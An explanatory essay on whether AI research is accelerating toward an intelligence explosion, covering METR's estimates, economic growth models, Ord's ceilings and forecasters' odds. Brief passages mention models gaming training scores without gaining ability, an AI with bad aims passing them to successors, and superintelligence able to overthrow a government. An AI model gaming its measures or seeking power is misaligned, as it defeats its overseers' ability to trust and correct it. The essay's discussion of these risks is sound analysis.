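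One of METR's seven examples is already out of date. The lowest known exponent for matrix multiplication, which determines how quickly the number of calculations grows with the size of the matrices, had barely moved from about 2.37 since 2010. According to Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, OpenAI published an AI-generated method in October that lowers it to 2.25, and a proof in November that no method can do better. This is a theoretical result about very large matrices, so it won't necessarily make training cheaper, but it shows that a record can improve suddenly after years of little progress.

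Companies may also be keeping discoveries about AI to themselves. Anthropic has limited how much its public model Fable 5 will help with developing frontier language models, so outsiders don't have the same tool as its staff. Tom's Hardware reports that in Anthropic's recurring internal test of how much faster a model can make training code run, the speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. The test covers a narrow, easily checked task, and the result does not mean that Anthropic trains its models 52 times as fast.

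### Will AI research follow mathematics?

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects AI to progress in AI research as it did in mathematics, where it went from modest help to solving famous problems within about a year. He accepts that AI is still worse than people at almost everything, but says it reaches or passes human level where researchers have many measures of success that a computer can check. He thinks AI research has plenty of these measures.

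Patel's main example is the first stage of training, where researchers measure success by how well a model predicts text it has not seen. A computer can calculate this exactly. He adds that better learning methods tend to work far beyond the task that inspired them. Researchers invented the transformer to improve translation, and they developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming. An AI that is good only at AI research could therefore produce successors that are good at many things. Patel expects such systems to make as much progress in one year as separates GPT-3 from GPT-6.

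One reader objected that he uses AI at work every day and sees nothing like this. Patel replied that he has long argued that models learn too poorly on the job to replace people. This is a fair answer because his argument only requires AI to be good at one job, not most jobs.

Another critic, Cindy Wu, argues that most of the work is in defining the measure. A model trained to raise a score often does so without gaining the ability the score was supposed to represent. Patel suggests measures that would be hard to cheat, such as how fast a system masters a video game it has never seen, how many open mathematical problems it solves, or whether a model that has read nothing written after 1700 can work out general relativity. These would be good tests of a finished system but are less useful for choosing between two small changes to a training method, since both resulting models would probably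 fail to discover general relativity.

Wu also says that good measures depend on data and practice environments, which people have to build. Patel cites a study he funded comparing datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in the first stage of training than better designs did, and the data had improved mainly because researchers filtered it better and generated more synthetic data. Machine-learning researchers can do both without expertise in other fields, so an AI system doing research might be able to as well. But the study used public datasets and covered only the first stage of training, so it offers little evidence against Reed's complaint that no data exist for many jobs.

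The contest to train a small model quickly is harder for Patel to explain. It is real AI research with an exact, easily checked measure of success, so if checkability were enough, AI should already dominate it, but by August it did not. Patel could answer that nobody had spent as much on this contest as companies spend on mathematics, and METR lists differences in spending among its possible explanations. A company could test that answer fairly cheaply by giving a large group of agents a few weeks and a generous budget to work on the contest.

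### A doubled pace or a rising one

The table compares three ways the acceleration at Anthropic could continue, and measures progress in years at the old pace. In the first, Anthropic gains one extra year of progress and then returns to its old speed. In the second, the pace doubles once and stays there. In the third, it doubles every year.

| Years since October 2025 | One jump, then the old pace | Pace doubles once | Pace doubles every year |
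|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | 14 |
| 4 | 5 | 8 | 30 |

After one year, the three totals are identical. The timing within the year gives some information, and the internal models are evidence against a single jump, but METR had only about a year of data from the faster period.

The difference between the last two columns is what matters for an intelligence explosion. On an index like AECI, a steady rise corresponds to exponential growth in software efficiency and compute combined. If the pace doubles once, growth is still exponential, but faster. Growth is super-exponential only if the pace keeps rising, as in the last column, and even there the values stay finite at every date.

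A one-time improvement in researchers' speed would raise the pace of progress only temporarily. Suppose software efficiency has been tripling every year, β is 0.5, and AI doubles the pace of software progress overnight but then stops improving as a research tool. In Jones's equation, the pace falls to 1.4 times its old level after one year and 1.2 times after two, because the company runs through the easier ideas sooner. The company ends up about 15 months ahead of where it would have been, much as in the first column. Progress stays in the second column only if AI keeps getting more useful to researchers, and the third column requires its usefulness to grow even faster.

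Cotra thinks AI will keep speeding up AI research. If the acceleration compounds, her simplest extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, as Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), but Anthropic redacted the details. Cunningham and colleagues' rough calculation gives less support to a self-sustaining loop, which would require researchers to become about 12 times as productive over 16 index points. The tenfold gain Cotra infers has probably taken more points than that, since Anthropic's best internal models are stronger than Opus 4.8.

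AI progress has sped up before without setting off runaway acceleration. In April 2026, Epoch AI fitted several curves to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted later results. Three of the four measures had accelerated. Two straight lines fitted those three best, one for older models and one for the reasoning models that arrived in 2024. The reasoning models brought a single jump and a trend two to three times as steep. Some curves that keep accelerating fitted individual measures about as well, so the data could not rule them out. The fourth measure, in which models get only five attempts to write working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

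Another year of index scores would help a great deal. If the pace stays at twice the old one, Anthropic will make about two more years of progress, measured at the old pace, by October 2027. If the pace doubles again, it will make about four. With the same relative uncertainty as METR's first estimate, the intervals around these figures would be 1.6 to 2.9 and 3.2 to 5.9, which do not overlap. A rise from 2 to 2.5 would be too small to detect this way. The comparison also needs new benchmarks that the best models have not nearly mastered, and it should include internal models, dated by when most staff could use them.

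Tests of research judgement would show whether AI is starting to replace the people who choose which ideas to pursue. If the next few models still score near chance when choosing between two proposals, people will remain the slow step. Companies could also report how long each generation takes to build and how much compute goes into experiments. Anthropic has already shared its forecasts of a future model's performance with METR. Once that model is out, publishing them beside the actual results would let readers see whether the pace had risen faster than its researchers expected.

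## Would faster AI research speed up the whole economy?

An explosion in AI capability would not automatically cause one in economic output. If AI did only some kinds of work, growth could stay close to its usual rate for decades, however well AI did that work. If AI and robots could do nearly everything, including building more robots, output could double every year or two. Most of the disagreement is about how soon the last tasks that need people will stop needing them.

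Computing power has already grown enormously without an explosion in economic growth, though many singularity stories don't separate an intelligence explosion from an economic one. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports a comparison by Charles Jones, the economist whose equation for technological progress is used above. A desktop computer today has roughly 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s, yet the American economy has kept growing at about 2% a year.

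### Cheap tasks and expensive ones

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones treat production as a long list of tasks, some done by people and the rest by machines. Automation moves tasks from people to machines. The tasks complement each other, so more of one can't fully make up for a lack of another. For example, a hospital would still need nurses even if diagnosis were free and perfect.

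When a task becomes cheap, people spend a smaller share of their money on it, and tasks that are hard to improve take up a larger share. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who described it in the 1960s. In farming, the standard example, productivity rose enormously while the sector's share of the economy shrank. Growth then depends on the weak links, which Aghion, Jones and Jones describe in a 2017 working paper as "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

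Suppose that half of all spending goes on tasks that AI can do, and that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5.

| Output of the AI tasks | Total output | AI tasks' share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | 50% |
| 10 times as much | 1.8 times | 9% |
| 100 times as much | 1.98 times | 1% |
| Unlimited | 2 times | 0% |

The middle column follows Amdahl's law for a tool that speeds up half of a job. At an elasticity of 0.5, the two formulas are the same except that shares of spending replace shares of time.

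Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give the general rule. If tasks that make up a share s of the economy become infinitely productive and nothing else changes, total output is multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))<sup>σ/(1 − σ)</sup>

where σ is the elasticity of substitution. When σ is 0.5, this is simply 1/(1 − s).

| Share of the economy made infinitely productive | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
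|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| 33% (half of all paid work) | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| 50% | 1.3 times | 2 times | 8 times |
| 90% | 2.7 times | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| 99% | 7.2 times | 100 times | 1,000,000 times |

Jones and Tonetti prefer an elasticity of 0.3. On that assumption, infinitely productive software would raise output by about 1%. If all cognitive work, which they put at half of labour income, became infinitely productive, output would rise by less than 20%.

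These figures are low partly because they are calculated as if everyone stayed in their old job. If AI took over all cognitive work, the people who used to do it could move to the remaining work. If they all moved, and were as good at it as the people already there, the gain at an elasticity of 0.3 would be 48% instead of 19%, which is still far from an explosion.

People's lives can also change a great deal even if total output rises only a little. Coey (2025) points out that cost disease is compatible with AI transforming broad sectors of the economy and greatly raising living standards. AI may cause harm even before the weak links improve. Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that damage to a single essential link can be very costly, so an AI that was superhuman only at software could still help someone hack the financial system.

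### An explosion that takes decades

Jones and Tonetti also estimate how much automation contributed to past growth. To find out which tasks machines took over and when, they had ChatGPT list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how far each was automated in different years. They conclude that machines improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. If American businesses had stopped giving machines new tasks in 1950, at least 87% of the growth in their productivity up to 2023 would not have happened, even with the machines improving as fast as they did.

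They call the ChatGPT measurement "heroic", and their result depends heavily on it. If tasks moved to machines only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the minimum gap between machines and people in private business falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

They then simulate the future with a feedback loop in which automation produces more ideas and ideas produce more automation. In the first scenario, machines keep improving at the same rate as they have across private business. Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been with steady growth. In the second, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and incomes become infinite shortly before 2060.

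Infinite income requires machines to take over every task. If 3% of tasks always need a person, growth eventually falls back to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year. The second scenario also begins with growth of 4.2%, about twice the actual rate, so the real economy has not begun to follow it.

The model has a threshold much like the one for r. A single number measures how strongly the feedback loop reinforces itself, and above 1 growth explodes even with a constant population. That number is 2.06 in the computer scenario and 0.95 in the private business scenario. Because 0.95 is so close to the threshold, a small error in the data could put the private business scenario above it. Even at 0.95, the growth rate eventually reaches 19% a year. In this model, weak links make the acceleration very slow, but it is much less certain whether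 growth eventually explodes.

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes the gap between economists' forecasts and those of AI researchers and executives largely to weak links. Jones and Tonetti base their automation rates on machines that each did a few tasks. But an AI that could learn most jobs would remove many weak links at about the same time, and the record since 1950 doesn't show how fast that would happen.

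### Looking for an economic singularity in the statistics

The economist William Nordhaus checked whether growth is heading for such a break in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), by testing for signs that should appear in economic data beforehand. He defined the singularity as growth above 20% a year. In July 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updated three of his six tests and added others.

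| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus's result | Stanford's rating, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour | Ambiguous | Not tracked |
| Productivity growth speeds up | Failed | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income rises | Passed, but a century or more away | Strong evidence |
| Capital grows faster than output, at an accelerating rate | Failed | Not tracked |
| Information technology's share of capital rises | Passed, but more than a century away | Mild to strong evidence |
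| Official figures miss a growing amount of productivity | Failed | Not tracked |

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. A Stanford lab sees "no decisive evidence of transformation at present". Of its 12 indicators, two show strong evidence, four show mild evidence and six are neutral.

The two strong ratings are weaker evidence than they seem. The lab compares recent data for each indicator with its 2010 level, so an old trend that continues counts as evidence. Both strong indicators, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, were already rising long before today's AI. Growth in output and productivity, which would have to change in an actual explosion, shows no break from its earlier trend.

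One of Nordhaus's failed tests, the ratio of capital to output, may also have been a poor test. The lab dropped it because an automated economy might get more output from each machine, which would lower the ratio. An economy can also fail every test and still be heading toward an explosion. In Jones and Tonetti's private business scenario, the economy looks the same for 75 years whether or not machines eventually do everything.

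Some economists think productivity growth is starting to pick up. Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, estimated that American productivity rose by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the average of the previous decade (Fortune, February 2026). He added that it would take several more periods of growth to confirm the trend. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* offers a more ordinary explanation. Output grew at about the same pace as in 2013–2019, while annual growth in labour input was 1.3 percentage points lower. Companies that kept too many staff after a downturn and then let them go would produce the same figures without any new technology.

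### Workers that factories can build

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reviews the case for economic growth above 30% a year. Its three main arguments all assume that AI can replace people in most or all tasks, so that companies can build more AI workers.

Whether growth would accelerate across the whole economy depends partly on returns to scale. For the American economy, Bloom and colleagues' data imply that r is only about 0.32, so doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by 25%. That is far too little for research to speed itself up. But in an automated economy, investment also buys more machines, which are the workforce. If doubling the machines alone multiplies output by more than 1.6, then doubling both machines and research effort more than doubles output, and growth becomes hyperbolic. For comparison, an ordinary second factory, with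 its own machines and workers, should come close to doubling output.

The second argument doesn't depend on new ideas. At 2023 prices, enough hardware to match one estimate of the human brain's computing power cost about $15,000. If that hardware could do the work of an average worker, an economy that invested a fifth of its income would grow by 30% a year just by adding AI workers and equipment. The result depends heavily on the price per worker, which is uncertain because estimates of the brain's computing power differ by orders of magnitude. At $60,000 per worker, the economy would have to invest more than half of its income to grow as fast.

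Erdil and Besiroglu's third argument is that automating most tasks within a few years would raise output so much that growth would be explosive for that period, even if it slowed afterwards. They then consider nine objections, including regulation and shortages of land and energy, and find none decisive. They put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at about even, but warn against confidence in that figure because it relies on applying growth models well outside the conditions in which economists have tested them.

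This is compatible with weak links, because growth in Jones and Tonetti's model also explodes once machines do every task. The dispute is over how long the last tasks will take to automate.

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) estimates how fast a fully automated economy could copy itself. He uses the US government's 2017 input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and adds the robots and chips needed to replace the workers. With 2017 production methods, physical output could double about once a year, or in well under two years once construction delays are included. If people consumed half the output, it would double every 20 months. Today's economy grows much more slowly mainly because it consumes about four-fifths of what it makes. It consumes that much because extra factories are useless without people to staff them.

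In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, Binder allows for cheaper, shorter-lived equipment and other changes in method, and his central estimate falls to between four and eight months. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) had reached a similar figure of about a year for robot factories that build robot factories. It also suggested that microscopic machines might eventually copy themselves in days or weeks, which is much more speculative.

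If physical output doubled every year, it would grow about a thousandfold in ten years. That is ordinary exponential growth at a constant rate, so an economic explosion would not have to be super-exponential, let alone singular.

Growth would be slower during the build-up than at its final pace. Hardly any suitable robots exist yet, and Binder expects the first doubling of electricity generation to take about four years. He measures physical output rather than GDP because prices would change too much for GDP to be meaningful. This choice avoids some of the conflict with Baumol's cost disease, since human services could dominate spending even while the number of factories doubled every year.

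Binder responds to the weak-links argument by pointing out that workers replaced by machines can move to the tasks that still need people. If one task in 20 still needs people, production can grow 20-fold before it runs short of workers. Jones and Tonetti's formula assumes displaced workers stay where they are, and gives a gain of only 3.6-fold at an elasticity of 0.3. Binder's figure is better if the remaining task is lifting or cleaning, but few displaced workers could do something like repairing the machines that make advanced chips. A comment on *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* suggests that chip production could be the main bottleneck, though the commenter still expects a fairly fast explosion.

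A reader who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a Forethought interview with Binder, objected that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. The objection is right, because the tables describe an economy in which AI already does everything people do, and Binder says current systems are not close to this.

### How fast companies put AI to work

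The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish three stages: progress in AI methods, development of useful products, and adoption of those products. Adoption is slow because organisations, laws and habits have to change too, as they did when factories switched to electric motors. It is even slower in areas such as medicine and driving, where mistakes can kill people and developers often discover them only through careful use in the real world. Faster AI research would speed up the first stage, but most of the delay would remain.

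Binder replies that slow adoption would delay an intelligence explosion by only a few years. He expects AI workers to spread more like newly hired skilled staff than like cars or railways, because a capable worker can fit into an existing company without the company being rebuilt. He adds that people have taken up generative AI faster than they did the personal computer. Narayanan and Kapoor object that this comparison is based on the number of users, not on how much they use the technology.

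The Stanford Digital Economy Lab found no break in output or productivity growth in national statistics by July 2026, which is consistent with slow adoption. This is good evidence that no economic explosion had begun by then, but weak evidence about AI that could do a whole job, because the AI in use still needs a person to give it work and check the results. Binder writes that he has tried to automate his own job without success. His comparison of AI with new staff depends on AI that learns a company's work as a new employee would, and today's models still learn poorly on the job. If that changed, companies could hire AI workers without redesigning much, and the spread of today's tools would be a poor guide to how fast they did it.

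## How much could change if the acceleration stops?

A great deal could change, because AI research would keep whatever speed it had reached when the acceleration stopped, just as a car that stops accelerating at 200 kilometres an hour keeps moving at that speed. If AI research settled at ten times its old pace, every year would bring a decade's worth of progress until growth reached a limit. Nobody knows how far away that limit is, and the best-known attempt to estimate it relies largely on guesses.

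### A shortest possible pass

Suppose each pass around the self-improvement loop doubles AI capability, the first pass takes 26 weeks, and each later pass takes 20% less time than the one before. Infinitely many passes would then take a total of 26/0.2, or 130 weeks, so capability would reach infinity at week 130.

Now suppose that no pass can take less than two weeks, perhaps because a company needs that long to train and test a new model. By Ord's theorem, capability then can't become infinite by any date. But this minimum doesn't change the first 12 passes, which raise capability 4,096-fold by week 121. By week 130 capability has doubled 16 times, a rise of about 65,000-fold, and it keeps doubling every two weeks until it reaches a limit.

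The table compares several floors. Capability starts at 1.

| Shortest possible pass | Capability at week 130 | Capability at week 182 | Week in which capability passes 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 weeks (no speed-up) | 32 | 128 | 364 |
| 13 weeks | 256 | 4,096 | 207 |
| 4 weeks | 8,192 | 67 million | 133 |
| 2 weeks | 65,536 | 4.4 trillion | 125 |
| No floor | no value | no value | 124 |

If capability could never rise much above 10,000, the two-week floor would delay it from reaching that level by less than a week. With a 13-week floor, the pace could at most double, but capability would still reach 10,000 three years sooner than at the original pace.

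The example is generous in one respect, since every pass doubles capability however high it already is. Ord points out that if each pass added a fixed amount instead, growth with a floor would settle into a straight line. He finds a fixed percentage per pass quite plausible, and on that basis he describes an explosion in four phases:

1. People do the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace.
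2. AI takes over more of the work and the passes get shorter, so the growth rate rises. This phase is super-exponential.
3. The passes cannot get any shorter. Growth is exponential again, but much faster than in the first phase.
4. Capability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

A low ceiling could remove the third phase. In the example, a ceiling at about 1,000 would end growth around week 116, while the passes were still getting shorter.

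People inside the process might get little warning of the fourth phase. Ord models a ceiling by subtracting a term that starts out tiny and grows until it cancels the growth:

dA/dt = f(A) − f(A)<sup>2</sup>/K

Let f(A) be A<sup>2</sup>, let K be a million and let capability start at 1, so that the ceiling is 1,000. Capability follows the hyperbola 1/(1 − t) very closely at first and reaches 10 at time 0.9. Its percentage growth rate rises until capability is 577, more than halfway to the ceiling. Capability reaches 990 by time 1.002, and the slowdown from 577 to 990 takes less than 0.3% of the total time.

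### What could form the ceiling

Ord lists six kinds of limit at which an explosion might level off.

- **Intelligence itself.** Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments to learn about the world. It could still lose a game in which its opponent started with a big enough advantage, and it could not predict chaotic systems far ahead.
- **Resources.** The solar system has one of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars. If an AI that used the whole galaxy's energy would be more intelligent than one that used a single star's, the difference would take a very long time to close.
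- **Hardware.** The best possible silicon chip may be far below what physics allows.
- **Algorithms.** The best possible neural network may make much poorer use of a given amount of compute than some other design would.
- **Data.** An AI system may be very capable in general and still lack skills that no available data could teach it.
- **The starting system.** The first AI in the chain may have flaws that stop the process before any of the other limits matter.

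Ord thinks an intelligence explosion might stop well below the first of these limits. Some discussions assume it would end only there, and so treat the result as all-knowing or perfectly rational. Two explosions could also end at different levels, for example because one company began with a better design.

Some of these limits are less permanent than others. A company that reached the limit of silicon chips could look for a better material. So a plateau might last only until someone finds the next technique, but if that technique needs new factories, the wait could be long even with very capable AI researchers.

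### How far can software improve?

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, try to put numbers on both the speed and the ceiling. Their model starts when AI can do all AI research, and it keeps compute fixed. It has three unknowns, and they give each a range:

- **The initial speed-up** of software progress when AI takes over: 2 to 32 times.
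- **The returns to research, r:** 0.4 to 3.6.
- **The distance to the limits of software:** 6 to 16 years of AI progress at recent rates.

They treat each doubling within a range as equally likely, draw many random combinations and simulate what follows. They conclude that an explosion would probably (about 60%) fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, with about a 20% chance of fitting in more than ten.

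A "year" here means a year of progress from better software and more compute together. Software has supplied roughly half of that, so three years of AI progress takes six years of software progress. An average speed-up of six times would be enough to fit this into one year. The middle of the range for the initial speed-up is eight, and the chance that it starts above six is about 60%. The first result therefore depends mainly on how much faster research becomes as soon as AI takes over, and much less on whether it accelerates afterwards.

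Making ten years of progress in one year requires an average speed-up of 20 times, which most draws reach only if progress accelerates. It also requires ten years' worth of possible improvements. About half of the draws for the distance fall short of that, and in those cases an explosion would run out of improvements before making ten years of progress, however fast it was.

The estimate of the distance matters a lot, and it is the most speculative part of the model. One reference point is the human brain, since people learn to do research with far less computation than today's AI systems use. To estimate how far software might go beyond the brain, the authors asked people what improvements they could imagine and how large each might be, then had others review the answers. In a comment on the paper, one of its authors accepted that the uncertainty is much greater than the model's range implies,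 and that a wider range would make really dramatic explosions more likely. Extending the range further down as well would also make small explosions more likely.

James Tillman, a research fellow at Forethought, doubts one of the arguments for very large gains, according to Forethought's summary of his conversation with Davidson. The argument uses Chinchilla scaling, a set of formulas that DeepMind researchers published in 2022 for balancing a model's size against the amount of training data. Applied to brains, the formulas imply that the ideal brain would be the size of a honeybee's and learn for a million years. A honeybee has about a million neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a person. It is hard to believe that a brain that small could hold what a human expert knows, however long it studied.

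### A century of technology in ten years

An AI system that could do any kind of research would also speed up other sciences. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that this would probably bring a hundred years of technological progress in less than ten.

Their argument is that AI research effort would far exceed the human total soon after matching it, because it was growing much faster. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year worldwide. When they wrote, AI research effort was growing about 25-fold a year, because each year companies had 2.5 times as much compute for running AI systems and needed about a tenth as much to run a system of a given ability.

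They do not assume these rates will last. They expect the compute used in the largest training runs to grow by another factor of 10,000 before it meets limits such as power supply, and they allow for a thousandfold gain from better training algorithms. Together these make a ten-millionfold increase over a decade, or about fivefold a year, which is half the recent rate or less. On their argument, a century of progress could therefore happen in a decade even as progress in AI itself slows.

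To illustrate this, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. The first people land on the moon in 1929. About 200 days pass between the discovery of nuclear fission and the first test of an atomic bomb. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer an ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within a day, they would probably have chosen a much riskier course.

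If everything sped up equally, including people's thoughts, history would run faster but turn out the same. Problems arise because some things do not speed up. MacAskill and Moorhouse offer a second version in which technology advances at its actual pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Institutions with fixed schedules would have the same problem. A government elected for four years would face as much technological change as governments now face in forty years.

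They expect such a decade to raise several decisions that would be hard to reverse, including who controls new weapons, who owns resources in space and what rights digital minds should have. AI advisers could help with some of these, but people would still have to understand the advice and agree on it, and some problems would arise before AI was good enough to trust. Some agreements might also be possible only in advance. For instance, countries and companies may agree to share power while nobody knows who will have it, but whoever ends up with it would have little reason to agree.

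This is a much stronger claim than saying that AI research alone would explode. By Amdahl's rule, technology as a whole can advance ten times as fast only if the steps AI doesn't speed up originally took at most a tenth of the time. Drug trials take far more than a tenth of the time needed to develop a drug. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that fields with slow or expensive experiments would lag behind others, such as mathematics and computer science. A decade like this might therefore bring a century of progress in some fields and perhaps twenty years in others. Even this uneven progress would strain institutions if the fast fields included cyberattacks or autonomous weapons.

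### Is an explosion the right thing to worry about?

The economics blogger Noah Smith writes that almost every discussion of AI safety he hears in San Francisco is about whether recursive self-improvement is near and whether companies should slow down to prevent an intelligence explosion. He thinks this may be the wrong way to frame the debate.

There is a good case for his view. The harm an AI system can do depends on its abilities, whether it acquired them suddenly or gradually. A system that could help a small group make a dangerous virus would be just as dangerous after ten years of steady progress as after one year of explosive progress. A debate about explosions can also give false reassurance, because even if r is below 1 and progress eventually slows down, AI may become very dangerous before it does.

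The main reply is that speed affects how well people can respond. Ord argues that faster AI research would probably speed up the creation of risks more than the work that reduces them, such as safety research, a company's own deliberation and society's efforts to understand what is happening. He also argues that each new model would be a bigger step from the last, so society would have less chance to learn from the harm done by systems of intermediate power. And if one AI system with bad aims did much of the research, it could pass those aims to all its successors.

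Faster progress also widens the gap between rivals. Suppose one company is three months behind another. If both speed up tenfold but stay three months apart, the leader will be ahead by what used to be two and a half years of progress. That could turn a slightly better product into a decisive military or economic advantage.

Ord notes that a constant tenfold speed-up would already bring many of the dangers of an intelligence explosion, even if the pace rose no further. He writes this case as A(10t), which is the old curve with time running ten times as fast. During a six-week safety test, developers could then build a rival system that would have taken more than a year at the old pace.

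Smith is right that the danger does not depend on an explosion, and that the usual definition of one can distract from a large but steady speed-up. But whether progress keeps accelerating, the question he wants to set aside, still matters for policy. If progress stays at twice its old pace, as METR's estimate for Anthropic would imply if nothing else changed, regulators could adapt by doubling their staff or testing earlier. But if the pace keeps doubling, any fixed testing schedule will soon be too slow.

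### What forecasters expected in late 2026

Informed people gave very different odds of an explosion in the next few years. In a discussion that Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who led *AI 2027*, gave a more than 50% chance that an explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind and co-author of the review of explosive economic growth, put the chance at 10 to 20%.

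Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about software. Erdil accepts that better AI will make better use of a fixed stock of compute and data. But he does not think the evidence justifies much confidence that this loop would continue through many factors of ten and deliver something like ten years of progress in six months. Kokotajlo thinks it is slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027. He expects today's weaknesses, such as the need for huge amounts of data, to disappear fairly quickly after that.

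Paul Christiano's estimate lies between theirs but covers a shorter period. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes Patel's summary of it as a one-in-three chance, if nobody slows down, of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. By contrast, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, predicts that models will be superhuman at engineering for large clusters of chips within a few years. He thinks this will make experiments much easier without dramatically changing the nature of the models.

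| Forecaster | What he expects | When | How likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | An explosion that produces AI better than any human expert | Before 2029 | Over 50% |
| Erdil | The same | Before 2029 | 10 to 20% |
| Erdil | Full automation | By 2040 | 50% |
| Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government, if nobody slows down | Within a year | 1 in 3 |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030, possibly in 2027 | No figure |
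| Lambert | Superhuman engineering, but no general superintelligence | Within a few years | No figure |

These forecasts are hard to compare because each is about a different event. Full automation could arrive without an intelligence explosion, and an AI that surpassed every expert might still be unable to overthrow a government. All of the forecasts concern finite levels of capability.

Forecasts of when superintelligence will arrive can also change quickly. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said it was at least the better part of a decade away. Between about August and mid-November, he shortened his estimate to a few years at most, largely because of AI's results in mathematics. That was a reasonable response to surprising evidence, but a forecast that can change so much because of results in a neighbouring field was not based on much direct evidence about AI research.

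Patel and Lambert agree that AI will soon do the engineering very well, but disagree about how much that would achieve. Patel points out that AI solved one of mathematics' most famous problems without showing that it could ask deep questions or open new fields. He thinks AI research depends even less on these abilities, and gives the transformer as an example. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas argues that someone could have invented it two years earlier, since other researchers had already found its central idea useful. AI might find the next big advance through persistent search if that advance is also a new combination of known ideas, but Lambert's forecast looks more plausible if it requires an idea that nobody has had.

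Kokotajlo and Erdil agreed that their odds were not hugely different, and that a serious plan was needed even at the lower odds. They are right for most purposes. Few people would board an aircraft with a 10% chance of crashing, and a government that prepared only for dangers it thought more likely than not would neglect most of the dangers it faces. The odds matter more for steps that require large sacrifices and are hard to repeat, such as a pause, which Erdil considers premature.

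Kokotajlo's and Erdil's predictions for 2027 should be easy to tell apart. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam, the largest online games shop, and robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.
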